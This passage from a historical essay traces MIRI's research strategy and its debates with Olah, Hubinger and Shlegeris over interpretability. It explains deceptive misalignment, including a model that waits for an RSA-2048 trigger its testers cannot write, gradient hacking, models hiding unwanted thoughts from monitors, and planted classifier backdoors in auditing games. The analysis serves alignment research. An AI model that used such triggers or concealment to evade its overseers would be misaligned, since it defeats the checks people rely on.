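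He also expected the work to be hard to speed up, since people can't clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others. This was a reason to begin before AGI was close.

His model of success was *Logical Induction*. He pointed out that machine learning researchers weren't using it and weren't supposed to. It provided a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, which nobody could do even in principle a few years earlier. He cared more about that change than about any theorem in the paper. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that without the concept of deconfusion the institute's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

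Soares then gave an example of a confusion that remained. Deep Blue, the chess computer, and AlphaGo would not try to take over the world even on an implausibly large computer, partly because they reason only about a board. Some alignment problems therefore seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world. But it is hard to say what that means:

1. It might mean that the possibilities the system considers literally include reality itself. But ancient people reasoned well about the world without any idea that physical equations describe it.
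2. It might mean that the system builds a small internal model of the whole of reality. But then someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard does not.

Someone inspecting a trained network to learn whether it reasons about the real world would face the same difficulty. She might identify everything each part responds to and still not know whether the parts together form a model of the world. Soares didn't draw this conclusion, but it is the best argument in his post that inspection needs theory.

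Soares compared MIRI's current thoughts to Michael Faraday's notes on electricity and magnetism, which filled hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell expressed them in a few equations. But Faraday was experimenting with real magnets and coils, and Maxwell needed those results. The comparison therefore gives some support to people who study real networks, who could claim at least as fairly that someone will later extract the theory from their notes.

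### "Too opaque to align"

Soares explained why MIRI was not trying to make existing systems more robust instead. Robustness research aims to keep a system working well when conditions change. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of ordinary photographs but only 40% of photographs that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Better training might raise the 40% to 80%, but people would still not know what the classifier was looking for. MIRI's sense was that even after major progress on robustness, an AGI built on principles like those of current systems "would still be too opaque to align in practice".

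This is a clear answer to the opacity question, though Soares offered it as a judgement, not as the conclusion of an argument. It also concerns robustness research, which can leave a system as opaque as before, whereas interpretability researchers try to reduce the opacity. To use the sentence as an argument against interpretability research, MIRI would have had to add that people could not learn to read such systems well enough in time.

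Soares did not discuss interpreting trained networks anywhere in the post. He came closest when he wrote that AGI would be especially dangerous if people developed it with brute-force, "difficult-to-interpret techniques", and that MIRI was not particularly focused on deep neural networks. MIRI's 2017 remark about multi-year delays is more informative about feasibility. It concerned aligning systems and not just interpreting them, allowed for exceptions, and suggested that the obstacle might be a lack of time more than an impossibility.

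In a footnote, Soares allowed that the easiest way to build an AGI that people could align might use descendants of gradient descent and deep learning. He also wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of producing AGI, most of the value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. He therefore thought theory might help people who had only trained networks to work with, but he didn't say whether they would use it to interpret those networks.

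The programme still drew on agent theory. Soares described it as continuous with MIRI's earlier research, and told readers who weren't excited by logical inductors that they probably wouldn't like it. In 2017 he had written that understanding good reasoning would help designers put it in transparent boxes, and the programme was an attempt to build such boxes. If he thought that even designers who chose every part of a system needed a theory, he probably thought that people inspecting a network nobody had designed needed one too. This is an inference, because he did not say whether inspection would be enough without a theory.

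MIRI put its researchers to work on the new foundations and on agent theory. Soares thought that most people worried about AGI were doing outreach, or choosing technical problems partly to draw others into the field, and that MIRI would do more good by working directly on the central problems. He said Christiano was also doing this, and he recommended the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley to anyone who wanted to work on AI safety. He didn't rank interpretability against MIRI's own research.

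### Research behind closed doors

In the same post, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit.

One reason not to publish the results was that they might help other people build more capable AI. Soares contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer gives each number a lower and an upper bound, such as 1.4142 and 1.4143 for the square root of 2, instead of a single rounded value. This makes errors visible but doesn't speed up anything else, so it would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares didn't know which of these MIRI's results would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out. The worry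 was particularly reasonable for a new optimisation method meant to apply as widely as gradient descent.

He had other reasons too. Writing up half-formed ideas takes time and helps few people. Researchers also held back in their thinking when they might have to publish an idea or worry about its consequences. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing discussed would be shared outside.

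Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to recruit people, get feedback, help outside researchers and raise money, and he expected these drawbacks to be substantial. The LessWrong commenter TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, understood the policy but said that duplicating MIRI's insights would be frustrating. Donald Hobson suggested publishing rough notes once MIRI was confident they were safe, so that future recruits could learn from them.

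Soares said that, for the moment, outsiders had to judge the work mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He reported one definite result. While working on the new research, he had solved the original version of a problem about how a system can trust its successors. He said that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." In a fundraising post that season, MIRI (2018) still described the paper as forthcoming.

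When Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, recommended a $3.75 million grant in 2017, it recalled that it had found the technical quality of MIRI's earlier, more public research difficult to evaluate. In 2020 it recommended another $7.7 million, an amount set by combining committee members' judgements. The larger grant shows that the committee valued MIRI, but it is weak evidence about research that the public couldn't see.

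### How the programme ended

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon. MIRI's total spending, which included its other work, rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to about $6 million in 2019. MIRI expected to have a research team of 20 by February 2020.

In December 2019 Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady, and that he felt less confused each week. As an example, he said that MIRI's researchers might notice that order theory, the mathematics of rankings in which some things can't be compared, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed not to have exciting results sooner, but still expected them "reasonably soon".

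A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He still described it as an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on methods like gradient descent. He thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) more mildly reported that the institute had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back.

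This outcome counts against deconfusion as a way of measuring progress. Soares's weekly sense of becoming less confused may have been accurate, but it did not predict that within a year he would no longer think the project worth his main effort.

He wasn't sure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Another team hoping to build transparent AI could try again if MIRI executed a good idea badly, but would need more time if the subject was too hard, and should try a different approach if the theory was wrong. Because MIRI kept the details private, nobody outside can tell which it was, and someone could unknowingly repeat the attempt.

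The failure is also only weak evidence that transparency by design is impossible, since MIRI tried it for about three years. Some staff, including Soares, kept some hope in the theory. A few left MIRI, others tried to rescue the project, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI said in January 2024 that it had continued to support the research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. In the discussion of the 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee, speaking for himself, said that what he called the research push of 2020 and 2021, probably the same programme, had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

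MIRI kept agent theory when it gave up the new foundations. Its 2020 update highlighted public work from that year on how to divide the world into an agent and its surroundings, and on how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered.

The failure made inspecting trained networks relatively more important. If nobody can offer a readable replacement for gradient descent in time, people who want to understand advanced AI will have to study whatever gradient descent produces or persuade developers to wait. MIRI's leaders did not say this in December 2020, and they did not mention studying trained networks. They remained pessimistic about most other people's proposals and thought their next projects were unlikely to resemble the research then popular elsewhere. They considered hosting several different approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or carrying ideas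 from the failed programme into later work. Their public support for interpretability came later.

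## Two views of interpretability inside MIRI in 2019

In November 2019, while MIRI was still looking for a replacement for gradient descent, one of its researchers and a new recruit presented very different views of what people could gain by looking inside trained networks. Buck Shlegeris, who divided his time between MIRI's private technical research and recruitment, answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Hubinger, the new recruit, published a long account of the views of Chris Olah, who led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks.

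### Shlegeris on why MIRI did its research

A reader asked Shlegeris, in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019), to describe the general motivation behind MIRI's approach. He answered with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. If people build powerful AI with ordinary machine learning, they will probably use some kind of meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn.
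2. The resulting systems will be "completely uninterpretable", and people won't be able to fix their inner alignment.
3. By default, such systems won't cope with the strain of radically improving themselves, and their goals will shift by accident as they do it.
4. People can't fix this with "things like ML transparency or adversarial training or ML robustness".
5. The only hope is to have a much clearer picture of what we are doing when we build these systems.

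Inner alignment means getting a trained system to pursue the goal that its training rewarded. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a good goal to reward. Suppose engineers reward a robot for reaching the exit of a maze, and every training maze has a green door at the exit. The robot may learn to look for green doors. In a new maze with a green door somewhere else, it will navigate skillfully to the door instead of the exit. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Hubinger wrote with four co-authors including MIRI's Scott Garrabrant, made this distinction well known. Shlegeris thought the paper's ideas were extremely important.

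For the third step, he imagined trying to turn a ten-year-old into a physicist by giving the child mind-altering drugs and the ability to do brain surgery. The child might become smarter, but nobody could be confident that the result would be stable.

Shlegeris's remark about transparency was not an official statement of MIRI's position. He began his answer by saying that he was speaking very much for himself, and he had said at the top of the thread that he wouldn't be running his replies past anyone at MIRI. However, the question was about MIRI's motivation, and he linked to a view that he said was close to his answer. The argument is best read as his own statement of a case he shared with at least some colleagues.

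His other answers suggest he had some doubts about the case. He said he had joined MIRI without a strong view of his own about why its research made sense. Soares and Yudkowsky had impressed him, and he thought his functional programming experience made him more useful there than elsewhere. He described working on MIRI's approach, rather than another, as one of the two main gambles of his career.

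The reader who had asked the question replied that Shlegeris had argued that current methods will fail and that a new approach should make the system's reasoning clearer, but had not named such an approach or explained why it could work. The reader suggested two possible reasons. Shlegeris might know of no approach that stood out, in which case many different proposals for understanding these systems should be given similar chances of success and similar funding. Or he might see a strong case for one or two efforts, such as MIRI's theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, but find the mathematical intuitions behind it hard to communicate.

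Shlegeris did not reply. He was short of time by then, and most of his technical work was private, though he had said he didn't expect privacy to keep him from answering questions.

The reader's objection is a good one, because the argument needs a comparison that Shlegeris didn't make. Interpretability with only a 10% chance of making advanced networks safe would still be a better bet than a theory of reasoning with a 5% chance of arriving in time. His second step also assumes an answer to the feasibility question. Transparency can't fix networks that are completely uninterpretable, but he gave no evidence there that networks will be.

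### An input that nobody can write

Elsewhere in the same thread, Shlegeris gave interpretability a much larger role. A reader had asked which important points about AI alignment deserved to be better known. He said again that meta-learning might produce alignment problems, and mentioned deceptive misalignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. But this time he said that people could solve the problem with some combination of adversarial training and transparency techniques. (Adversarial training means searching for inputs that make a system behave badly, then training it not to.)

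He listed four components: limits on which machine learning techniques developers use, training that pushes the model towards transparency, tools for interpreting the model, and an adversarial setup that looks for questions on which it would behave unacceptably. If developers strengthen one component, the others can be weaker. For instance, if training makes a model easier to interpret, developers can use less powerful interpretability tools.

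Shlegeris thought that adversarial training could become powerful enough to catch ordinary inner misalignment, such as a robot's preference for green doors. But he thought preventing deceptive misalignment would require interpretability techniques powerful enough to get around "the RSA 2048 problem".

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number. It is the product of two large primes, and nobody has worked out which. Anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication, but finding 83 and 97 from 8,051 takes a search. The search is short for a number that small, but trying every possible factor of RSA-2048 would mean going through up to about 10³⁰⁸ numbers, and even the best known methods are far too slow.

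A model could behave perfectly unless its input contains two numbers, each greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048. The model can check this condition easily, but the people testing it can't write such an input, so it will pass every test they run. A deceptive model might use a condition like this as a sign that its testers are no longer in control, since the input could only come from a world with better technology than theirs. But someone who could read the network might find where it multiplies the two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048, even without knowing the factors.

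This is about the strongest argument for interpretability that anyone at MIRI had made in public by then, because it describes something inspection can do that no amount of testing can. It is also hard to reconcile with his statement that people can't fix these problems with things like transparency, and he did not say how the two fit together. Two of his four components change how developers build the system, so he may have meant that transparency fails on ordinary systems that developers made no effort to keep readable. Or he may have been putting MIRI's case more bluntly when asked to explain its research.

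### Hubinger's account of Olah

Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, described a far more optimistic position. Olah had worked at Google Brain before OpenAI and had helped develop several of the best-known methods for visualising what image networks learn. Hubinger wrote the post after a lot of discussion with Olah, but warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah thanked him for it in the comments, which suggests it was roughly accurate.

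The account is dated 1 November 2019 on the Alignment Forum, where Hubinger posts as evhub. MIRI called him its most recent hire in its *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019), published on 5 December, so he may have written the account before he started work there. Either way, it was not a statement of MIRI's position.

Hubinger explained his move to MIRI in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019). He had finished an internship with Christiano and others at OpenAI, and thought MIRI would be the easiest place to continue his research. He wrote that the decision did not represent "any substantive change in my beliefs regarding AI safety". MIRI made an exception to its policy so that his research could stay public by default, and Soares commented that the policy was meant to help researchers, not burden them.

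MIRI funded research that depended on transparency while its main programme tried to avoid opaque networks entirely. But Hubinger's hiring is not evidence that its senior researchers had adopted his view.

### Four uses for a readable network

According to Hubinger, Olah thought that interpretability could help with safety in four ways.

The most important use of transparency tools was auditing. Before releasing an AI, developers could use all their tools to check what it had learned. If it had learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, such as seeking green doors instead of exits, they could discard it and train another. Hubinger called this a "mulligan", a golf term for a second shot without penalty. Ideally, developers would also run these checks throughout development, as they built more capable systems.

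Olah's team measured its progress at this with the auditing game. One researcher secretly changes a working image classifier so that, for example, it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then has to work out exactly what the change was, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes.

The rule against looking at mistakes means the game tests players' ability to read the network rather than their luck. A classifier with 1,000 categories has 499,500 pairs, so a tester who tried them one by one might never get to dogs with cats. Someone who could read the network should find a connection from the parts that detect dogs and cats to the label "rifle". Olah hoped that people who could reliably win this game would also be more reliable at catching alignment problems. Researchers have since played versions of it with language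 models.

An auditing game, in which a researcher plants a fault beforehand, differs from auditing a system that is hiding one. Hubinger wrote that auditing could help quite a lot "as long as" the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools, perhaps because of deceptive alignment. If it is, the auditors may find nothing, but they can't tell whether that means the system is safe.

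This limit is serious, but it may be less severe for interpretability than for testing. A deceptive model can pass a test just by giving good answers. To fool someone reading its weights, it would need to influence how its own reasoning is stored, but gradient descent sets those weights. Some people worry, however, that a capable model might learn to steer its own training by choosing its behaviour carefully, which they call gradient hacking.

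Olah also thought interpretability could help researchers design models deliberately. Machine learning researchers mostly try many techniques and keep whichever scores best on standard tests. With much better tools, they could understand why a model works, use that understanding to improve it and predict where it will fail. Olah expected this to change attitudes too, and compared it to bridge building. People who had only seen bridges made by piling up wood might not realise what to worry about in a bigger one. Once they had seen someone analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice if nobody had done this for another bridge.

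MIRI also wanted developers to understand what they built, but it wanted them to choose an approach early on that would make their systems easier to understand. Olah wanted them to learn how to design systems by studying networks that gradient descent had already produced.

His third use was to give feedback on how a model reaches its answers as well as on the answers themselves, much as a teacher asks students to show their working. Hubinger thought this could be a big help with informed oversight, because Olah's tools would let the overseer look at the process without relying on the system's own report. For instance, the overseer could catch a novel-writing system that copies.

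The danger is that training rewards whatever satisfies the overseer's tools. If those tools would show copying, gradient descent can lower the penalty by removing the copying or by changing the network so that the copying no longer shows up. Olah and his co-authors had given this warning in an earlier article, which Hubinger quoted. As a partial safeguard, developers could keep some tools out of training and use them only for the final audit, just as researchers test a classifier on photographs they held back. But if developers retrain the network each time it fails the audit until it passes, the audit becomes part of the training.

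Finally, Olah suggested that people could use AI as a microscope. They would train a network to make predictions, examine its internals to see what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves, rather than train a system to act in the world. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would mainly let a linguist study everything the network had learned about languages, rather than provide translations.

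A microscope takes no actions, so nobody has to worry about what it will choose to do. Olah agreed that it would probably lose out to systems that act, and he was relying mostly on his other three uses for interpretability. Hubinger added that if the largest group of AI developers had a strong lead, it might be able to keep using only microscopes for a long time, perhaps long enough to learn how to align agents. MIRI's 2017 strategy had the same weakness, since it also depended on a careful project having a large lead.

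### Turning weights into code

All of this assumes that people can interpret networks very well. Hubinger reported that Olah saw his own belief that "very strong interpretability is at all possible" as one of the biggest differences between himself and many other people in AI safety.

Olah compared the task to reverse compilation. A programmer might write "if the income is below 20,000, reject the application", and a compiler turns this into long strings of numbers that a processor can run. A reverse compiler reconstructs a readable program from the numbers. Olah thought researchers could do something similar with a neural network. The resulting code might be gigantic, but people could understand it, and it would describe what the network really does. He contrasted this with most interpretability research, which tried to approximate what a network does in particular cases.

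Olah's evidence was that networks seemed to learn meaningful features. For instance, his team found that image networks detect left-facing dogs and right-facing dogs separately, then combine the two. In words, the rule might be "it is a dog if it is a left-facing dog or a right-facing dog". Olah thought researchers could understand all of a network's features with enough effort, if necessary by examining every neuron.

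One weakness of the comparison is that a compiler starts from a program that a person wrote, so a readable version must exist. Nobody wrote a program for the network, and part of its computation might have no reasonably short description. Nanda and colleagues later recovered something like code from a one-layer network, but that network only did addition, which people already knew how to describe.

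The length of the code matters too. Hubinger's example of how long it might be was the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which had more than 25 million lines in 2019. At 500 lines a day for 250 days a year, one person would need 200 years to read it, and 200 people would need one year. A company that spends billions on AI could afford 200 readers, but no single person would understand the whole system. Programmers have also overlooked serious security flaws in Linux for years, even though they could read every line.

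### How readability might change with capability

Olah did not claim that interpretability would always work. Hubinger described a graph that Olah liked to draw, with the strength of models along one axis and how easy they are to interpret along the other. The curve has four parts:

1. Very simple models are easy to read. In a linear regression that predicts house prices, one coefficient might say that each extra square metre adds $3,000.
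2. Somewhat stronger models are hard to read. Olah's theory was that they don't have the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly match the real thing.
3. Stronger models are easier to read again, because they can express the right concepts crisply. Olah had found that InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, was more interpretable than the less accurate AlexNet from 2012.
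4. Past roughly human level, models become harder to read because their concepts, though still crisp, are increasingly alien to people.

On this view, a researcher who found networks confusing in 2019 was perhaps looking at the worst part of the curve, and could expect networks to become easier to understand. This conflicts with the trade-off between capability and readability that Muehlhauser reported in 2013.

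The claim was a conjecture, and Hubinger's example compares only two image classifiers. Capacity also can't just mean size, because InceptionV1, the stronger model, has about a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet. The comparison doesn't show whether the same pattern would hold for a system that plans, or where the curve would turn down.

Other people found the conjecture plausible. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, interviewed Rohin Shah, a Berkeley PhD student. He thought more powerful systems would become more interpretable because they would use features that people also tend to use. He had reached this view without knowing Olah's, and he expected it to hold even for systems about ten times more intelligent than people. He hoped those systems could help align stronger ones.

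Hubinger went further than Olah, suspecting that the curve turns down only because the graph assumes a human reader. In Christiano's amplification scheme, people oversee an AI with the help of earlier AI systems. Hubinger thought that for overseers with this help, interpretability might keep rising, or at least plateau at a high level.

How reassuring the curve is depends on how fast AI improves. If systems take years to go from the level of a capable person to far beyond it, researchers can use their tools throughout the readable stretch, and Hubinger said the tools would then be pretty useful. If a system goes through that stretch in a week, the tools may only work on systems that aren't yet dangerous. Shlegeris said many people at MIRI expected fast progress at that point. He found their arguments somewhat persuasive when he talked to them, and Christiano's arguments for slower progress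 persuasive when he talked to Christiano.

### Does reading networks speed up AI?

Hubinger thought Olah's research would probably also make AI more capable. Olah agreed that this was a drawback, but was willing to bet that the benefits were larger.

Olah's reasoning depended on whether researchers who understand their models can beat automated methods that try out huge numbers of designs. If they could, he thought, AI would advance faster, but the field would also have switched to deliberate design, which he expected to help alignment a great deal. If they couldn't, interpretability would neither speed up AI nor change how people design it, but auditing models with it would still be useful.

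The bet is reasonable, but the harms and benefits might not be as closely linked as this suggests. A company could use one trick from an interpretability paper to train a better model without understanding how the rest of the model works. MIRI kept its results private partly because of this risk, whereas Olah founded a journal, *Distill*, to publish interpretability research and help people build careers on it. He wanted a large part of the field to study networks instead of building new ones, and hoped to recruit neuroscientists and biologists, who already knew how to study complicated systems that nobody designed.

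### Relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger had his own plan for using transparency, which he called relaxed adversarial training. When he joined MIRI, he wrote that his earlier post about it was still a fairly up-to-date account of what he thought needed to be done. His research focused on inner alignment for systems trained by amplification.

The plan tries to get round the problem of the input that nobody can write. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary has to produce an actual input that makes the model misbehave. Hubinger's version relaxes this requirement. It works roughly like this:

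1. The adversary describes a kind of situation, such as "the model has strong evidence that nobody is testing it", without having to produce an example.
2. An overseer estimates how likely the model is to meet such a situation in use.
3. The overseer also estimates how likely the model would be to behave unacceptably if it did.
4. The model's penalty is the product of the two estimates. Training pushes the adversary to find descriptions with high penalties and pushes the model to make the penalties low.

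Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model will meet such a situation. If the overseer can see that the model has a component that checks for signs of testing and switches to a different plan when it finds none, the overseer's estimate for the third step might be 50%, giving a penalty of 0.10. An overseer who had only watched the model's good behaviour might estimate 1%, giving a penalty of 0.002, and the method would then put almost no pressure on the model to change.

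The plan therefore requires transparency. Nobody can run the model on a situation that exists only as a description, so the overseer has to judge from the model's internals what it would do. Shlegeris made the same point in his remark about RSA-2048.

Hubinger thought that model diffing, a method Olah's team was developing, could help. It compares two models and describes the differences in terms of concepts instead of individual weights. An overseer could use it during training to compare a model with its earlier versions. If a component that detects testing appeared between versions, the overseer could notice it then, which should be easier than finding it later in a finished network. He suggested that this might also help with gradient hacking.

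The plan has the same weakness as Olah's feedback on process. The penalty depends on what the overseer can see, so training may favour models whose bad behaviour is hard to see over models that behave well. The plan also requires someone to define unacceptable behaviour, and for this Hubinger relied on the judgement of an amplified overseer instead of a mathematical theory of agents.

### Where Olah and MIRI really differed

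The stated disagreement in 2019 was about feasibility. Olah thought that people could read networks faithfully and completely, at least up to about human level. Shlegeris predicted that ordinary machine learning would produce systems nobody could interpret. In 2013 Amodei had called the difficulty of transparency the linchpin of his debate with Yudkowsky. New research could show who was right on this question.

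The disagreement about sufficiency was less explicit. If Olah is right and researchers can turn a powerful network into millions of lines of readable code, somebody still has to decide from that code whether the system is safe. Olah thought that auditors could recognise a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal. In 2018 Soares had thought that people were still confused about what it means for a system to reason about the real world, which suggests that he would have trusted the auditors' judgement less. But he hadn't applied this to Olah's proposal, and in Hubinger's account Olah never claimed that interpretability would be enough to solve alignment. Developers who find a problem in an audit still need a better approach to try next.

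A participant in Shlegeris's thread said that people around MIRI were fine with good reasoning arising in an AI without anyone designing it, provided that this didn't obscure whatever mattered for alignment and the system ended up safe and reliable. According to the participant, they studied decision theory because it seemed to reveal big holes in people's understanding of how decisions work, not because they wanted to program a particular theory into an AI. If so, MIRI had no objection in principle to a learned system that people had come to understand. It doubted that people would come to understand one without first clearing up their confusion about reasoning, which is a doubt about whether transparency was feasible as much as whether it would be sufficient.

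Hubinger's position lay between the two. Like Olah, he was counting on people being able to see inside trained networks. But he saw deceptive models as the central problem and did not think inspecting a finished system would be enough to deal with them, so he wanted to use transparency during training as one part of a larger method.

MIRI did little in public to settle the matter. Shlegeris said that the institute rarely changed its strategy after talking to people with very different views, such as Christiano, and that by not engaging more with critics it was probably increasing the risk of "barking completely up the wrong tree". He thought the risk was worth taking. Asked what he would do if he weren't doing his current job, one of his suggestions was to write up the case for scepticism about approaches like Christiano's and Olah's. He thought both researchers deserved better rebuttals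 from MIRI's perspective than they had received. Yudkowsky and Soares commented publicly on Olah's work only later.

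## MIRI's public support for interpretability from 2021

In December 2020, Soares wrote that MIRI's search for a readable replacement for gradient descent had largely failed. In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered questions from invited guests, most of them anonymous, in an online chat room. An edited transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, came out that November and includes his assessment of Olah's research.

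One guest asked Yudkowsky what he would have safety researchers work on if he were their dictator. He said the first reply that came to mind was "I don't know." Another asked how he felt about the safety community, and he said "very grim". He thought almost everyone was avoiding the hard central problems, because people like projects that they know will succeed and lead to a paper. He made a few exceptions. Christiano was at least trying to have foundational ideas, though Yudkowsky thought they were all wrong. Olah was going to get "far too little done far too late", but his work was on a path to something important, which made him exceptional in the field.

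Yudkowsky complained that when researchers needed to know whether a network was plotting to kill them, interpretability would give them only an interesting picture of the attention in layer 47. Attention is the step in which a language model calculates, for each word, how much to draw on each earlier word. In the sentence "The dog chased the ball until it got tired", a picture of one layer might show a strong link from "it" to "dog". A researcher could see from this that the network drew on "dog" when processing "it", but not how it used that information. A model that was planning to deceive her could have exactly the same link.

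A guest objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that he valued solving small problems just as much when there were decades to do it, and suspected that the guest expected AGI later and thought alignment was easier. His pessimism about Olah's work therefore depended largely on when he expected AGI, and someone who expected it in 2070 could accept everything he said about the state of interpretability and still be hopeful.

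Yudkowsky was no more hopeful about formal proof. Steve Omohundro wanted people to run only systems mathematically proven to respect certain limits, and pointed out that programmers can already prove limits on the rounding errors in a network's arithmetic. Yudkowsky asked how anyone would get from those proofs to what the system is trying to do in the outside world. He added that even if a new kind of machine learning stored its knowledge in a more structured form than long lists of numbers, the machine would still have learned the structures by itself. They would come without explanatory comments and would match human concepts badly. MIRI had spent about three years looking for a more readable kind of AI, and its founder was now saying that a readable format would leave much of the problem unsolved.

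The transcript annoyed some researchers. One imagined a world in which the founders of cancer research insisted that experiments on cells could never lead to a cure, turned to very abstract mathematics, found it too hard and declared cancer incurable. Another thought Yudkowsky was more like someone who wants to cure ageing and keeps meeting people who offer radiotherapy. The first comparison is unfair to Yudkowsky in one respect, because he had singled out Olah's work for praise, and that work is about the closest thing in AI to experiments on cells. It is fairer as a description of MIRI's own research, since MIRI had mostly left that kind of work to others.

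### What *AGI Ruin* says about transparency

In June 2022 Yudkowsky wrote a long numbered list of his reasons for expecting disaster. MIRI's website has a later edition, *AGI Ruin*. Nine of the items are under a heading about transparency and interpretability.

In the items on opacity, Yudkowsky wrote that people have no idea what happens inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of a large network, and that even if they could see past the numbers, they would probably find thoughts too alien to translate into human ones. Olah also expected alien concepts, but only in systems beyond human level, whereas Yudkowsky thought GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was very likely full of them already. Researchers can settle this disagreement by examining the concepts inside such models.

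Other items concern checking a system's output. If an AI designs a new protein, people can read the design but can't work out everything the protein will do. Yudkowsky argued that an AI whose plans people can follow to the end must be weaker than people in that field, so it can't do much that they couldn't. He also wrote that an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive. He didn't present these items as a case for interpretability, but they make a good one, because if people can't judge a powerful system by its behaviour or its plans, they have to look at what goes on inside it.

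Yudkowsky thought that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared this to the history of the sigmoid, a function that most neural networks used for decades and that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is never more than 0.25, so a training signal that passes back through ten sigmoids shrinks to about a millionth of its size or less, leaving the weights aside. The later ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its slope for positive numbers is 1, so the signal does not shrink in this way. ReLU was simpler and worked better, but the field took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky expected the simple ideas for alignment to take just as long to find, and he thought nobody would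 have that much time.

### From detection to repair

Yudkowsky also argued that interpretability would not be enough to prevent catastrophe even if it worked. If engineers at DeepMind saw that a network still too weak to kill anyone was planning to, they could refuse to run it, but Facebook's AI laboratory might destroy the world with its own system two years later. In that case, he wrote, the engineers would only have let everyone die with more dignity. Knowing that a medium-strength system is planning to kill people would not enable anyone to build a high-strength system that isn't.

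The engineers could throw the network away and train another, as Olah hoped auditors would. Whether this works depends on how often training produces an aligned system by luck. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that one run in ten does, and that the engineers' tools catch 90% of misaligned systems and never flag an aligned one. Out of 100 runs, 10 aligned and 9 misaligned systems pass, so a team that retrains until something passes gets an aligned system about 53% of the time, up from 10% without the tools. If only one run in a thousand produces an aligned system, about 100 misaligned systems pass for each aligned one, and the team's chance is about 1%. The tools improve the odds tenfold in both cases. Yudkowsky thought that current methods were very unlikely to produce an aligned superintelligence, so for him the second case was the realistic one.

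They could also train the network until the warning disappears. Yudkowsky wrote that this selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Olah and his co-authors had raised a similar concern years earlier. If the forbidden thought helps the network do its job, gradient descent favors hiding it over removing it, because only removing it would hurt performance.

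Engineers could instead design a better system on purpose, but they would need to know what to build and how to build it. Yudkowsky wrote that with existing methods nobody knew how to put a particular property inside a system, or verify that it was there, rather than just train visible behaviour. He also admitted that MIRI had tried and failed to solve the button problem from the 2014 agenda, which was to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to get itself shut down. An engineer who could read every thought in a network would still not know which thoughts should replace them, and agent theory was supposed to supply that kind of knowledge.

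The argument is weaker if engineers learn more than the fact that something is wrong. If they compared versions of the network from different stages of training, as Hubinger proposed, they might see when the bad goal appeared and what in the training caused it. They could then change the training. Yudkowsky would reply that the lesson comes from a medium-strength system, and that problems may return after a patch once a system becomes smarter. He offered reasons for expecting this, mainly the case of human evolution, but no experiments. Research could partly answer whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, at least for systems weak enough to study safely.

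One reader of the list thought it had left out further problems with relying on transparency. The reader argued that even perfect tools couldn't verify a finished model without access to the way it was trained, because a deceptive model might have used cryptography to make its deception look like random numbers, as with messages hidden in pictures of cats. This worry supports Hubinger's plan to watch models throughout training. The reader also cited Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can look at any program and decide whether it has a given interesting behaviour. The theorem is less worrying than it sounds, because it only rules out a method that works for every possible program. People can still understand a particular program, as Nanda and colleagues largely did with their network for addition.

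Detection would help much more if it persuaded everyone to stop. In Yudkowsky's story, it persuades only DeepMind. In 2022 he thought that even if all the powerful developers held back together, this would only delay the disaster unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

### Soares's three conditions

In July 2022, Soares reviewed the main proposals for aligning AI in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, through imagined conversations with the people behind them. He warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of their plans. He asked whether each plan dealt with what he called the sharp left turn, when a system's abilities suddenly start to carry over to many new kinds of problem but whatever had kept its goals in line does not.

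His imaginary Neel Nanda asks, "What if we get a lot of interpretability?" Soares replies that this would be great, and that he "full-throatedly" endorses humanity putting more effort into it. But he thought it would solve the hard problem only if the field succeeded so wildly that three things were true:

1. The tools still work on fairly difficult concepts after the sharp left turn.
2. The AI turns out to have an architecture that people can easily aim at a concept of their choice.
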